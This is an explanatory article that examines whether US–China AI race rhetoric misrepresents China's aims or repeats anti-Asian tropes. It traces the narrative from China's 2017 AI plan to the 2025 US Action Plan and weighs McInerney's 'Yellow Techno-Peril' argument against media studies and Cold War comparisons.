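# Critiques of anti-China framing in AI race and AI safety arguments

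## What is the US–China AI race story, and what do its critics object to?

The AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) first, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. American officials and technology executives have often made this claim since 2017. Some AI safety advocates (people and organisations concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as loss of human control) have made it too. Proponents usually use it to argue for domestic policies such as more public money for AI, lighter regulation, or a ban on selling China the best chips. Hawkish framing means presenting AI policy mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win.

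Critics say that the narrative gets China wrong, exploits prejudice against Chinese people, and causes harm. They tend to raise these objections together, and defenders tend to answer them together, although evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

### The claims inside the story

The strong form of the narrative makes three claims. The first is that the United States and China are both racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. The second is that whoever gets there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The third is that a Chinese victory would be the worst outcome. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *How Silicon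 Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article on the narrative's history in the online AI publication Transformer, quotes the line.

The conclusion that America must put winning above almost everything else depends on all three parts. Without the first, the United States may be the only country racing and have time to be careful. Without the second, coming first is still valuable, as a large export industry is, but a rival can catch up later. The third part is a stronger claim than it looks. Someone who believes that the Chinese government would use AGI to oppress people can still deny that this is the *greatest* risk, and so reject the conclusion, because an AI system that nobody controls might be worse.

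According to Transformer, senior officials in the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the idea that whoever reached AGI first would seize lasting dominance became popular in Washington. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with those officials "came back to China". This is good evidence of the mood among officials, but weaker evidence about which of the three claims any particular official held.

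Several of President Trump's advisers have since dropped AGI from the race story. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, as the White House's lead on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". This is a race for market share, so even strong evidence that China is not trying to build AGI does not refute it.

### How the story grew, 2017 to 2025

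On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a development plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. AGI was not among these targets. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted to build a "first-mover advantage". It also admitted that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it gave an ageing population, health care and industrial upgrading as reasons for the plan alongside national security.

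The State Council wrote that it had drawn up the plan according to the requirements of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party as well as its own. The term "party-state" reflects this arrangement and means the Party together with the government bodies it directs. It does not cover Chinese firms, Chinese citizens or emigrants from China, and much of the dispute is about whether a speaker who says "China" distinguishes them from the party-state.

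American defence and technology circles noticed the plan immediately. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Congress then created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its *Final Report*, released on 1 March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". It asked the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, to control exports of chipmaking equipment jointly with allies, and to stay at least two generations ahead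 of China in chips. The report still supported some contact with China. It recommended talks with competitors about AI and crisis stability, and easier immigration for AI talent, along with stricter visa vetting to limit "problematic research collaborations".

In this debate, "export controls" means US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the main controls on 7 October 2022 in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls restricted exports of certain high-performance chips and required licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories of that kind would face a "presumption of denial". Officials cited weapons development, faster military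 decision-making, and surveillance and other human rights abuses as reasons, but did not mention AGI. Transformer traces the policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate, but that worry grew among senior officials after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. The military grounds are therefore better documented, at least for October 2022.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled far more expensive American ones. The economist Acemoglu (2025) blamed the release for a "massive drop" in the share price of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of under $6 million, but Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that this excluded earlier research and experiments. On 26 January Andreessen posted that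 R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, also quoted a post that called DeepSeek "a ccp state psyop", making no distinction between the firm and the party-state. On 27 January US stocks lost over $1 trillion in value and Trump spoke of "a wake-up call for our industries". David Sacks took the episode as proof that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules, because China had not imposed similar ones. Meyer replied that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

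Six months later, the race became the official starting point of American policy. The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." That sentence does not name China, but one of the plan's headings is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies," and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the policy as a bid for supremacy in the race with China. According to the plan, the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan also compares the contest to the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had expressly rejected four years earlier.

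### Securitization

International relations scholars have a word for part of what happened over these years: securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen School developed the idea in the 1990s. If an audience accepts a speaker's claim that survival is at stake, measures that would ordinarily need long argument can go through quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a clear example in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* when he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Calling this securitization does not settle whether the threat is real, since a government can securitize a real invasion or an imaginary one.

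*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) applies much the same reasoning to AI. Once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat a choice among several reasonable policies as a yes-or-no question about national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. Firms have taken advantage of this. Andreessen's investment firm funded a campaign website that warned that SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI".

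Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Her remark is an insider's impression. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) also reports her view that if everything becomes a national security issue about China, then nothing does, a worry that hawks might share.

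### Who makes each charge, and who defends the hard line

The charge of inaccuracy comes mainly from specialists in Chinese policy and AI governance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, holds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adopts his judgement, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the related argument that the existing race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. These sources are less independent than the number of titles suggests, since Transformer drew much of its history from a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The critics deny that the party-state is racing to AGI for the sake of lasting dominance, not that it competes in AI, which is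 clear from the 2017 plan.

AI ethics critics, the scholars and campaigners concerned mainly with discrimination, labour, surveillance and corporate power in present AI, have criticised the AI race story as racist. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, called the dominant accounts of China's technological rise "often Sinophobic" (hostile to China and Chinese people). They objected to the phrase "clean networks", meaning networks free of Chinese technology, because it uses hygiene as a metaphor for keeping the Chinese out. Kerry McInerney, a scholar of race and technology, has linked such rhetoric to the Yellow Peril, a Western fear since the nineteenth century that East Asian peoples will overrun or dominate the West.

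Whittaker and colleagues characterised the rhetoric in their introduction to a series of essays, but did not measure how common it is. They wanted both Chinese and American actors to answer for rights violations, and did not excuse the party-state. They also complained that people who picture China as a monolith overlook the Chinese gig workers and citizens who object to these abuses.

Some critics in both groups say the race story does harm, but they differ on what the harm is and who suffers it. Some fear weaker regulation, which would hurt Americans first. Others fear that mistrust will wreck cooperation on AI safety. Others are concerned about Chinese-origin researchers (those born in China or of Chinese descent, whatever their citizenship) and point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme of 2018 to 2022 against economic espionage linked to China. *Superintelligence and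 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the possibility of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which China, even if it is not racing now, feels compelled to start once the narrative takes hold.

The White House, Aschenbrenner, and Dario Amodei are on the other side. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Think tanks have defended competition on broader grounds. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), welcomed the commission's report as the start of a much-needed national strategy for technology. Some participants do not fit clearly on either side. Critics of the AGI story quote Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks that China is "running several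 different AI races" at once, including races for efficiency and for adoption. But Chan also told Congress, as Capelouto reported, that the response to China's approach should include export controls.

### Why the charges are independent

In 2022, Bureau of Industry and Security officials claimed that China's party-state uses advanced computing to monitor its own citizens. This claim can be made about a government, by naming the agencies and systems involved. It is racist to say instead that the Chinese are obedient by nature and will always build such machines, but if the officials' claim is true, the surveillance is still real.

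Showing that the race narrative is false doesn't show that it is xenophobic. Suppose an analyst reads in China's 2017 plan that the country means to be the leading centre of AI by 2030, mistakes this for a plan to build AGI, and warns Congress. She would have made the same mistake with a French plan in the same words, so her error doesn't depend on what she thinks of Chinese people. Critics who find ugly language in a speech, likewise, still have to show that its argument is wrong.

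Whether a claim does harm is a separate question from whether it is accurate or carefully worded. An accurate, carefully worded warning can still frighten the other side into speeding up. This is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. A false claim may do little damage if nobody with power acts on it.

Each charge therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Judging accuracy means looking at Chinese budgets, policy documents and computing capacity. Judging racism means looking at the wording, and at whether the speaker would say the same of another authoritarian state with the same record. Harm is the hardest to establish, because the critic must show what would have happened without the rhetoric, and the two governments had plenty of other reasons to distrust each other. The remedies also differ. A false claim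 needs correcting, a true claim in racist language needs only rewording, and the harm done by a true claim has to be weighed against the value of the warning.

In practice, each of these faults can contribute to the others. After DeepSeek released R1, Aravind Srinivas, the founder of the AI company Perplexity, told CNBC that it was a "myth" that "Chinese are just good at copying", Hetzner reported. Anyone who believed that myth would have struggled to foresee DeepSeek's success. This prejudice makes China look weaker than it is, whereas critics of the race narrative usually have the opposite error in mind. The narrative's harm can also affect its accuracy. If the fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy is sound, a false story about a Chinese race to AGI could become true because enough people in Washington acted on it.

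## Do AI race stories repeat old racial tropes about Asia?

After DeepSeek's release, Srinivas dismissed as a "myth" the idea that Chinese engineers can only copy. Scholars of Asian American history usually study this idea together with an older fear that Asians are about to overtake the West, and several of them hear both in American talk about Chinese AI. If they are right, Americans would talk differently about an equally powerful rival that was not Asian. The Soviet Union was such a rival for more than forty years, so the way Americans talked about it offers some evidence.

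### The Yellow Peril

In the United States, the fear began with white workers, who accused Chinese labourers of driving down wages. They had come to California during the gold rush and later built much of the first transcontinental railroad. In 1882 Congress passed the Chinese Exclusion Act, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years. Congress extended the act in 1892 and 1902 and repealed it only in 1943.

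The phrase "Yellow Peril" came from Europe in the 1890s. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany supposedly dreamed that a Buddha seated on a dragon was threatening to invade. According to an opinion essay in The New Republic (2021), he used the idea to build alliances with other empires and to justify invading China before the East could conquer the West. China had just lost a war to Japan and was too weak to conquer anyone, so the Kaiser's fear can't have come from an estimate of Chinese power.

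Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) makes the fullest case against AI race rhetoric on racial grounds. It quotes a 1971 dictionary entry that gives "yellow peril" two meanings: a danger to Western civilisation from the growing power of "Oriental people", and a threat to Western living standards from Asian labourers who will work for very low wages. Both meanings treat a people as the danger. McInerney sees the core of the trope as the merging of a country's government, culture and economy with its population, including emigrants and their descendants.

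The target of American hostility toward Asians could change within days. Two weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Time magazine ran an article on how to tell Chinese "friends" from Japanese enemies. Chinese Americans were now seen as loyal allies, though the law still kept their relatives out of the country. American hostility had followed foreign policy, as one would expect in a war, but the article also taught readers to sort their neighbours by their facial features.

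### Techno-Orientalism and the panic over Japan

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary scholar Edward Said argued that Western writers had for centuries described the East as backward, passive and feminine, and had revealed more about themselves than about the East. Japan in the 1980s did not fit that description, since it made better cars and televisions than the United States did. In 1995, David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the term techno-Orientalism for the Western response of depicting East Asia as technologically advanced but inhuman, robotic or menacing. They described a Western anxiety that "Japan is the future" and that this future was displacing Western modernity.

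David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu widened the idea in a 2015 collection of essays. They argue that Western films, novels and political speech imagine Asians as either too primitive in their technology or too advanced, and that the two images can coexist. This perhaps makes the concept too flexible. If reports that Chinese AI is backward and reports that it is ahead both count as techno-Orientalist, it is hard to say which reports would not. The concept is more useful when applied to how a writer explains China's performance. A writer repeats the trope by crediting a Chinese success to a robotic national character rather than to money, training and good engineers.

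The American panic over Japan in the 1980s is the best historical reason to take the charge seriously. As McInerney points out, Japan was a democracy and a military ally, so neither communism nor fear of invasion can explain the panic. Representative John Dingell of Michigan blamed "little yellow men" for the car industry's troubles. Americans also had ordinary economic reasons for alarm, since Japan ran the largest trade surplus with the United States of any country and Detroit was laying off workers. But for most of the decade British investors owned more American business than Japanese investors did, and few Americans worried about a British takeover.

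In June 1982 two white autoworkers, Ronald Ebens and Michael Nitz, beat Vincent Chin to death with a baseball bat near Detroit. A witness had heard one of them say they were out of work because of people like Chin. Chin, a draftsman, was Chinese American, not Japanese. The two men pleaded guilty or no contest to manslaughter, and a judge gave them probation and a fine. Ebens denied any racial motive, and in 1987 a federal jury acquitted him of violating Chin's civil rights.

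For McInerney, the killing shows how easily fear of a country extends to anyone who resembles its people. The historian Ian Shin drew the same parallel at a University of Michigan panel on DeepSeek. The parallel is a fair warning about what can happen, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because the anger in Detroit came from mass layoffs that people could see around them, and Chinese AI has so far put few Americans out of work.

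### McInerney's argument

McInerney uses the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" to describe how older fears of being overrun or controlled by China return in American coverage of the AI arms race. In an earlier essay for the AI Now Institute, she wrote that she did not aim to defend the Chinese state's AI policies "in any way", and she mentioned its violent persecution of the Uyghurs. She examines the assumptions that make this way of talking seem normal, which people can share without malice, rather than what particular politicians feel about Chinese people.

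The argument starts from "The Clash of Civilizations" (1993), in which the political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures, not ideologies or economies. Huntington wrote that people can change sides in an ideological conflict, but that in a conflict between civilisations the question is "what are you?", and nobody can change the answer. McInerney thinks that American officials and journalists now describe competition over AI this way, and that this rules out cooperation in advance.

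Her best example comes from Craig Smith, a journalist who worked as a correspondent for the NSCAI. In 2019 he attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius, whose philosophy supposedly left the government free to collect whatever data it liked. Smith wrote that Chinese citizens may grumble about controls on their liberties, but they accept them "with a docility that surprises Western observers". He was explaining a party-state policy by the character of the Chinese people, which he traced back 2,500 years. Taiwan shares the Confucian inheritance but holds competitive elections, which counts against his explanation.

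A second example is Lieutenant General Richard Moore of the US Air Force, who in July 2023 contrasted American military AI with that of rivals. "Our society is a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass," he said, adding that not everybody does. Moore based a claim about weapons policy on religious heritage, though he did not name China in the words McInerney quotes.

Other examples are weaker. The NSCAI called the rivalry a "value competition", but the values could simply be democracy and dictatorship, a contrast that Chinese dissidents also draw. Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council think tank, writes that Sputnik woke America's "animal spirits". McInerney interprets this as a struggle between species too, but economists have used the phrase for business confidence since Keynes.

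McInerney then turns from civilisations to character, and says the coverage portrays Chinese competitors as untrustworthy, devious and brutal, just as earlier coverage portrayed the Japanese. This part of her argument has the least support, because most of the evidence is about Japan or consists of labels that other scholars have given to American attitudes, such as "global cheater". It is also the part where a trope is hardest to tell from a true report. In 2020, for example, federal prosecutors accused four Chinese military officers of hacking the credit agency Equifax and taking the data of nearly 145 million Americans. *Digital technology races between China and the US* (Xie and Jiang, 2025) includes the case among its newspaper examples. The accusation against these officers is not evidence about Chinese people in general, and it becomes a trope when somebody uses it as a reason to distrust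 a graduate student from Shanghai.

The argument's final point is that Americans treat people of Chinese descent as extensions of the Chinese government. In 2018 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, called China a "whole-of-society" threat that needed a whole-of-society response. Donald Trump reportedly said that almost every student from China is a spy. In 2021 Tom Cotton and two other Republican senators introduced the SECURE CAMPUS Act, which would have denied Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and engineering. McInerney likens the bill to the Exclusion Acts and places the China Initiative in the same tradition.

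Wray's phrase could be a claim about the party-state, that it recruits through companies and universities as well as its spy agencies, or it could mean that everyone in Chinese society is a suspect. Trump's remark can only be read the second way. The failed bill resembled exclusion in that it would have refused people without any evidence about them as individuals. But it applied by citizenship, so an American of Chinese descent would have kept every right to study, while the Yellow Peril trope covers people of Asian descent whatever their citizenship.

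McInerney published before DeepSeek released R1, so the reaction to R1 is a small test of whether the pattern recurs. In February 2025 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China. We are in an AI arms race". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, took this remark as part of a slide into "us vs. them" thinking, in which the Chinese must lose for humanity to progress. Sankar's remark was belligerent, but it was about a country, and an American could have said the same about Russia. Whoever called DeepSeek "a ccp state psyop" likewise accused a government, though without evidence.

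The members of the Michigan panel saw the racial element in stereotypes and double standards about China. Tara Fickle, who teaches Asian American studies, said that DeepSeek produced "a sense of cognitive dissonance" in people used to thinking of China as a place that manufactures things but does not invent them. The writer Jeff Yang complained that Silicon Valley celebrates the rapid adoption of new technology at home but finds it frightening in China. Povolny noted another double standard. DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square, but in January 2025 Google's Gemini listed Xi Jinping's human rights abuses while refusing similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu.

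Someone who trusts American courts more than Chinese ones has a non-racial reason for a double standard. Povolny doubts that American institutions will justify that trust for much longer, given Trump's threats to ignore federal judges. Fickle's point is harder to answer this way, because courts and elections have no bearing on whether Chinese engineers can invent. People who were astonished that they could had doubted the engineers' ability.

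### What her method can show

McInerney collected her material in 2022 and 2023 as a research fellow for the AI Now Institute. She set up daily Google alerts for eight phrases, including "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", skimmed the headlines, and saved relevant articles in a database, focusing on American media. She then read their language closely. This is a sound way to show that a trope exists, because one clear example is enough, such as Smith's passage on Confucian docility.

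McInerney's method cannot show how common the trope is. Her search phrases favoured stories about rivalry, and she does not count the articles she passed over. She has no figures to support her claim that coverage "increasingly" frames the race as a contest of civilisations. Several of her most vivid quotations, from Smith and Kempe in 2019 and the NSCAI in 2021, are also older than the alerts. She did not study readers, so she cannot say whether the language made anybody more hostile to Chinese people. She also did not read American coverage of French, Israeli or Russian AI, which might contain some of the same talk of survival and supremacy.

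### Counting the coverage

Other researchers have mostly counted talk of an AI race and of threats, not racial language. For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched nearly eight million articles that American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of the articles that mentioned AI, only 1.3 per cent in 2020 described it as a competition, and more than 95 per cent over the whole period used none of the four storylines the team looked for. The search was narrow, since it required a term such as "Sputnik" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It also picked up commercial rivalry, and the competition articles named Google more often than any other organisation. The figures make it unlikely that readers of ordinary AI news in 2020 saw AI described as an arms race every day, but they stop two years before ChatGPT and can't show what followed.

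Xie and Jiang coded 2,106 reports on Chinese digital technology in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2023. Neutral reports outnumbered negative ones, but the negative ones were longer and drew on more kinds of source. The Journal leaned towards stories of market competition, while the Times made relatively more use of threat and confrontation. Most of the sources were officials or companies. In the Times, government supplied 35.4 per cent of sources and corporations 37.5 per cent. Newspapers may sound like the White House on China partly because their reporters use officials as sources.

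Their coding would not detect a racial trope, since its threat categories are cybersecurity, intellectual property, technology, military security and personal data. *"China threat" agenda in American media and public perception of China*, by Zheng, Du and Xu, sorts the threats in 30,795 articles from 1999 to 2019 into ideological, military and economic ones. An article that called the Chinese sly by nature and an article about a stolen chip design could be put in the same category.

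Negative coverage of Chinese AI does not settle whether these stories repeat racial tropes, because American news is negative about many subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a comparison of news stories about AI across world regions, links the cautious tone of North American coverage to a general negativity in North American news. A negative article about Chinese AI can be evidence of an attitude toward China only if it is more negative than the same newspaper's coverage of American AI.

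Studies of wording come closer to McInerney's question. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the "Oversight of AI" hearings in Congress in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses tied unfettered AI development to American values and how senators took up the theme. One speaker warned that "the Chinese" were insisting on AI that reinforces the core values of the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese rules from 2023 do require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", but the party-state made those rules, not the Chinese people. Referring to a government as if it were the whole people is common in everyday speech ("the French have raised the pension age") and mostly harmless, but it does more damage when some listeners already suspect that the people and the government are one.

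The most useful count compares Asian countries with one another. *Sociotechnical imaginaries and digital orientalism in social media discourses* (Nguyen, 2025) covers about 2.1 million English-language tweets from 2010 to 2021 that contained the word "tech" and the name of China, India, Japan or South Korea. Nguyen used software to group the tweets by topic, then read samples and labelled the largest groups by hand. In an average year, more than 18 per cent of the China tweets he classified concerned cyberattacks, geopolitics and conflict, and the share passed 30 per cent in 2019 and 2020, when the US government was acting against the telecoms company Huawei. For India it was about 3 per cent. Surveillance made up 1.1 per cent of the China tweets and almost none of the India ones.

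Commentators on Japan mostly admired its robots, trains and self-driving cars. Nguyen found no sign that they saw Japanese technology as a threat to the West, forty years after Dingell's "little yellow men" remark. If being East Asian were enough to make a country look threatening to Americans, Japan should still look threatening. South Korea did attract more than its share of tweets about cyberattacks and conflict, but a count of tweets by topic does not show whom they blame, and the share may be high because North Korean hackers attack South Korea.

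The openly racist tweets that Nguyen quotes are about India. Jobs were the topic that most distinguished the India tweets, accounting for nearly 11 per cent of them and 1.5 per cent of the China tweets. Among the job advertisements, he found complaints about outsourcing and jokes about call-centre workers who supposedly could not understand their callers. The fear of cheap Asian labour, the second half of the old dictionary definition, now seems to be directed at India, so people who look for the Yellow Peril only in talk about China could miss it.

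Nguyen reads the China tweets as "digital orientalism", a selective view of the East through its technology. He also applies the term to flattering pictures of Japan, so it raises the same difficulty as techno-Orientalism. A defender of McInerney could explain his results by saying that the trope appears only when an Asian country grows strong enough to challenge the United States, as Japan did in the 1980s and China does now. But the same tweets would be expected if Americans simply feared strong rivals, so telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with a strong rival that was not Asian.

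### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet Union was that rival, and much of the language now used about China, including "Sputnik moment", "arms race" and "space race", dates from the Cold War. The Intercept (2019) mocked people who call AI a new space race while forgetting how close the original came to nuclear war. Americans exaggerated Soviet strength too. McInerney herself cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who describe how the United States built unneeded missiles because it wrongly believed that the Soviets were ahead.

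Even the mixture of contempt and dread that scholars call techno-Orientalist has a Soviet counterpart. In the early Cold War, Americans joked that the Russians could not smuggle an atomic bomb into New York in a suitcase because they had not yet perfected the suitcase. Sputnik then alarmed them. In *Rocky IV*, released in 1985 during the panic over Japan, the Soviet boxer is a near-silent giant who trains wired to computers. General Moore's remark about a moral compass also has a Cold War precedent. Congress added "under God" to the Pledge of Allegiance in 1954, largely to set the country apart from atheist communism.

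Americans also described their competition with the Russians as a race, overestimated their rival, spoke of national survival, drew a moral contrast between the two sides, and swung between scorn and alarm. A critic who cites any of these habits as a sign of anti-Asian racism has to explain why it also appeared in the rivalry with Russia.

It does not account for remarks that Kiron Skinner, then director of policy planning at the State Department, made in Washington in April 2019. She said that the Cold War had been "a fight within the Western family" and that China was the first great-power competitor the United States had faced that was "not Caucasian". She was speaking about foreign policy in general, not AI. Her claim about China is wrong, since the United States fought Imperial Japan for nearly four years. Her description of the Cold War also conflicts with Huntington, who placed Russia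 in a separate Slavic-Orthodox civilisation. But Skinner was herself comparing China with the Soviet Union, and race was among the differences she named. McInerney has to infer this assumption from the wording of other speakers, whereas Skinner, a senior official, stated it outright. One official's remark does not show that the government held this view as policy, and the remark is notorious partly because officials so rarely say such things.

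The comparison with the Soviet Union is less clear for cultural explanations like Smith's. Cold War Americans generally attributed Soviet obedience to communism and the secret police, which a revolution could remove, whereas Smith attributed Chinese obedience to the permanent influence of Confucius. But George Kennan, the diplomat who designed the policy of containing Soviet power, also appealed to inheritance. In his famous 1947 article, he traced the Soviet leaders' distrust of peaceful coexistence to "the Russian-Asiatic world" from which they came, making the Russians seem alien by nature by describing them as partly Asian.

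Present-day Russia offers a second comparison. *Divided Frames, Rival Others* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, examines 5,396 New York Times articles about China and 7,009 about Russia from 2020 to 2024. The Times covered Russia as a war, a leader and a distant place, but tied China to markets, technology and American domestic politics. In the China coverage, technology competition predicted hostile judgements better than military or territorial conflict did. One would expect this pattern if techno-Orientalism shaped the coverage, but also if China competes with American technology firms and Russia does not. The thesis also finds that the language changed in 2022, when the invasion of Ukraine, the Shanghai lockdowns and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan led the Times to describe China more as an authoritarian threat. This change would not have depended on those events if the picture of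 China were purely racial.

The comparison most clearly fails to explain why people were suspected because of their descent. Investigators in the McCarthy years ruined many Americans over their politics, but having Russian grandparents did not by itself make a person a suspect. The New Republic's essay recounts how, in the same years, the FBI tapped Chinese Americans' telephones, stopped them from sending money to relatives in China, and gave 40 Chinese American associations 24 hours to hand over full membership records. The United States was fighting Chinese troops in Korea for part of that time and never openly fought Soviet ones, so Chinese Americans and Russian Americans were not in quite the same position.

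Senator Cotton defended his visa bill by comparing open access for China to letting Soviet scientists into American laboratories during the Cold War. But few Soviet citizens could leave their country, and those who came on scientific exchanges did so under an agreement between governments. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese students have come, most of them independently. Because of this difference, even a counter-intelligence officer with no racial views would have had more reason to think about foreign students in 2021 than in 1961.

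The Second World War is a closer match, because the United States fought Germany and Japan at the same time. The government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. It interned about a tenth as many Germans, mostly after reviewing individual cases. Part of the difference is that there were far too many German Americans to remove. General John DeWitt, who recommended the removal, gave another explanation in February 1942. He wrote that the "Japanese race is an enemy race" and that American birth and citizenship had not changed this.

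## How can concern about the Chinese state be told apart from xenophobia?

The Japanese government was a real enemy. General DeWitt's mistake was to treat everyone of Japanese descent as part of it, including American citizens. Few people who write about Chinese AI would say what he said, but the word "China" makes it easy to make the same mistake without noticing, because it can refer to a government, a company or a family in California.

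### What "China" can refer to

"China" often means the party-state, which makes the laws, commands the police and the army, and funds chip factories. It can also mean a company such as Huawei or DeepSeek, which has its own customers and seeks profit, though the party-state can pressure it. In a sentence like "China published more AI papers last year", it means researchers in China, most of whom decide neither government policy nor company strategy. In discussions of spying, it sometimes includes people of Chinese descent abroad, such as students with Chinese passports, naturalised Americans, and people whose families came from Taiwan or Malaysia and never lived under the Communist Party.

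Evidence about the party-state is weaker when applied to Chinese companies, and weaker still when applied to individuals. An order from the State Council is direct evidence of what the government wants, weaker evidence of what a company will do, and no evidence about an engineer of Chinese descent in Seattle.

Even concern about individual Chinese companies can combine several worries. *Beyond Huawei and TikTok* (Williams, 2020) describes American concerns about Huawei and the video app TikTok as "multidimensional" and hard to break down into separate security risks. One person may fear that a firm will hand over data to Beijing, while another simply dislikes losing the market to that firm.

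### Wray's "nontraditional collectors"

On 23 July 2019, FBI Director Christopher Wray told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no country posed a more severe counter-intelligence threat than China. The FBI had more than 1,000 open investigations into attempted intellectual property theft, nearly all involving China, according to Voice of America's *FBI Director* (2019). Wray said that China increasingly used "nontraditional collectors", such as businessmen, scientists, academics and graduate students, to gather intelligence. He also said there was no real difference between the Chinese government and either the Communist Party or the private sector.

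Few specialists would disagree with him about the government and the Party. His claim about the private sector goes much further. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial company, days after Ma had criticised them in public. Regulators would have had little need to do this if Ant and the government were the same thing.

Wray did not say that a graduate student from Shanghai works for the Chinese government too, though a senator who accepted everything he said could easily conclude it. His written statement for the same hearing, *Oversight of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2019), described a kind of espionage "typically carried out by students, researchers, or businesspeople operating front companies", without naming a country in that passage. This was a claim about what many spies do for a living, not about how many students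 spy.

About 370,000 Chinese students were enrolled at American colleges that year. Even if each of the 1,000 investigations had concerned a different Chinese student, and all of those students had been guilty, fewer than three in every thousand Chinese students would have been thieves. This estimate leaves out any spies the FBI missed, but it also treats every case as if it concerned a student, when many concerned companies and hackers.

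Wray was more careful later. In *FBI Director Christopher Wray's Opening Remarks*, delivered to a China Initiative conference in February 2020, he spoke of "certain kinds of graduate students and researchers" working on China's behalf. That July he said explicitly that the threat was not about the Chinese people or Chinese Americans. But a university can't work out from "certain kinds" which kinds he meant, and a dean with no better criterion may fall back on surnames. The shorter wording also spreads more widely. When the law firm King & Spalding summarised the 2019 hearing, it put "nontraditional collectors" in a single list with the Chinese government, the Party and "private sector entities".

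### What the National Intelligence Law demands, and of whom

People who distrust Chinese companies and citizens often cite China's National Intelligence Law, enacted on 27 June 2017. Under Article 7, organisations and citizens "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", as translated in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help. Tanner found no clause that explicitly allows anyone to refuse. The law punishes people who "obstruct" intelligence work, but it doesn't define "intelligence" or specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help, but Tanner doubted that this would protect companies much, since officials could still approach their employees as citizens.

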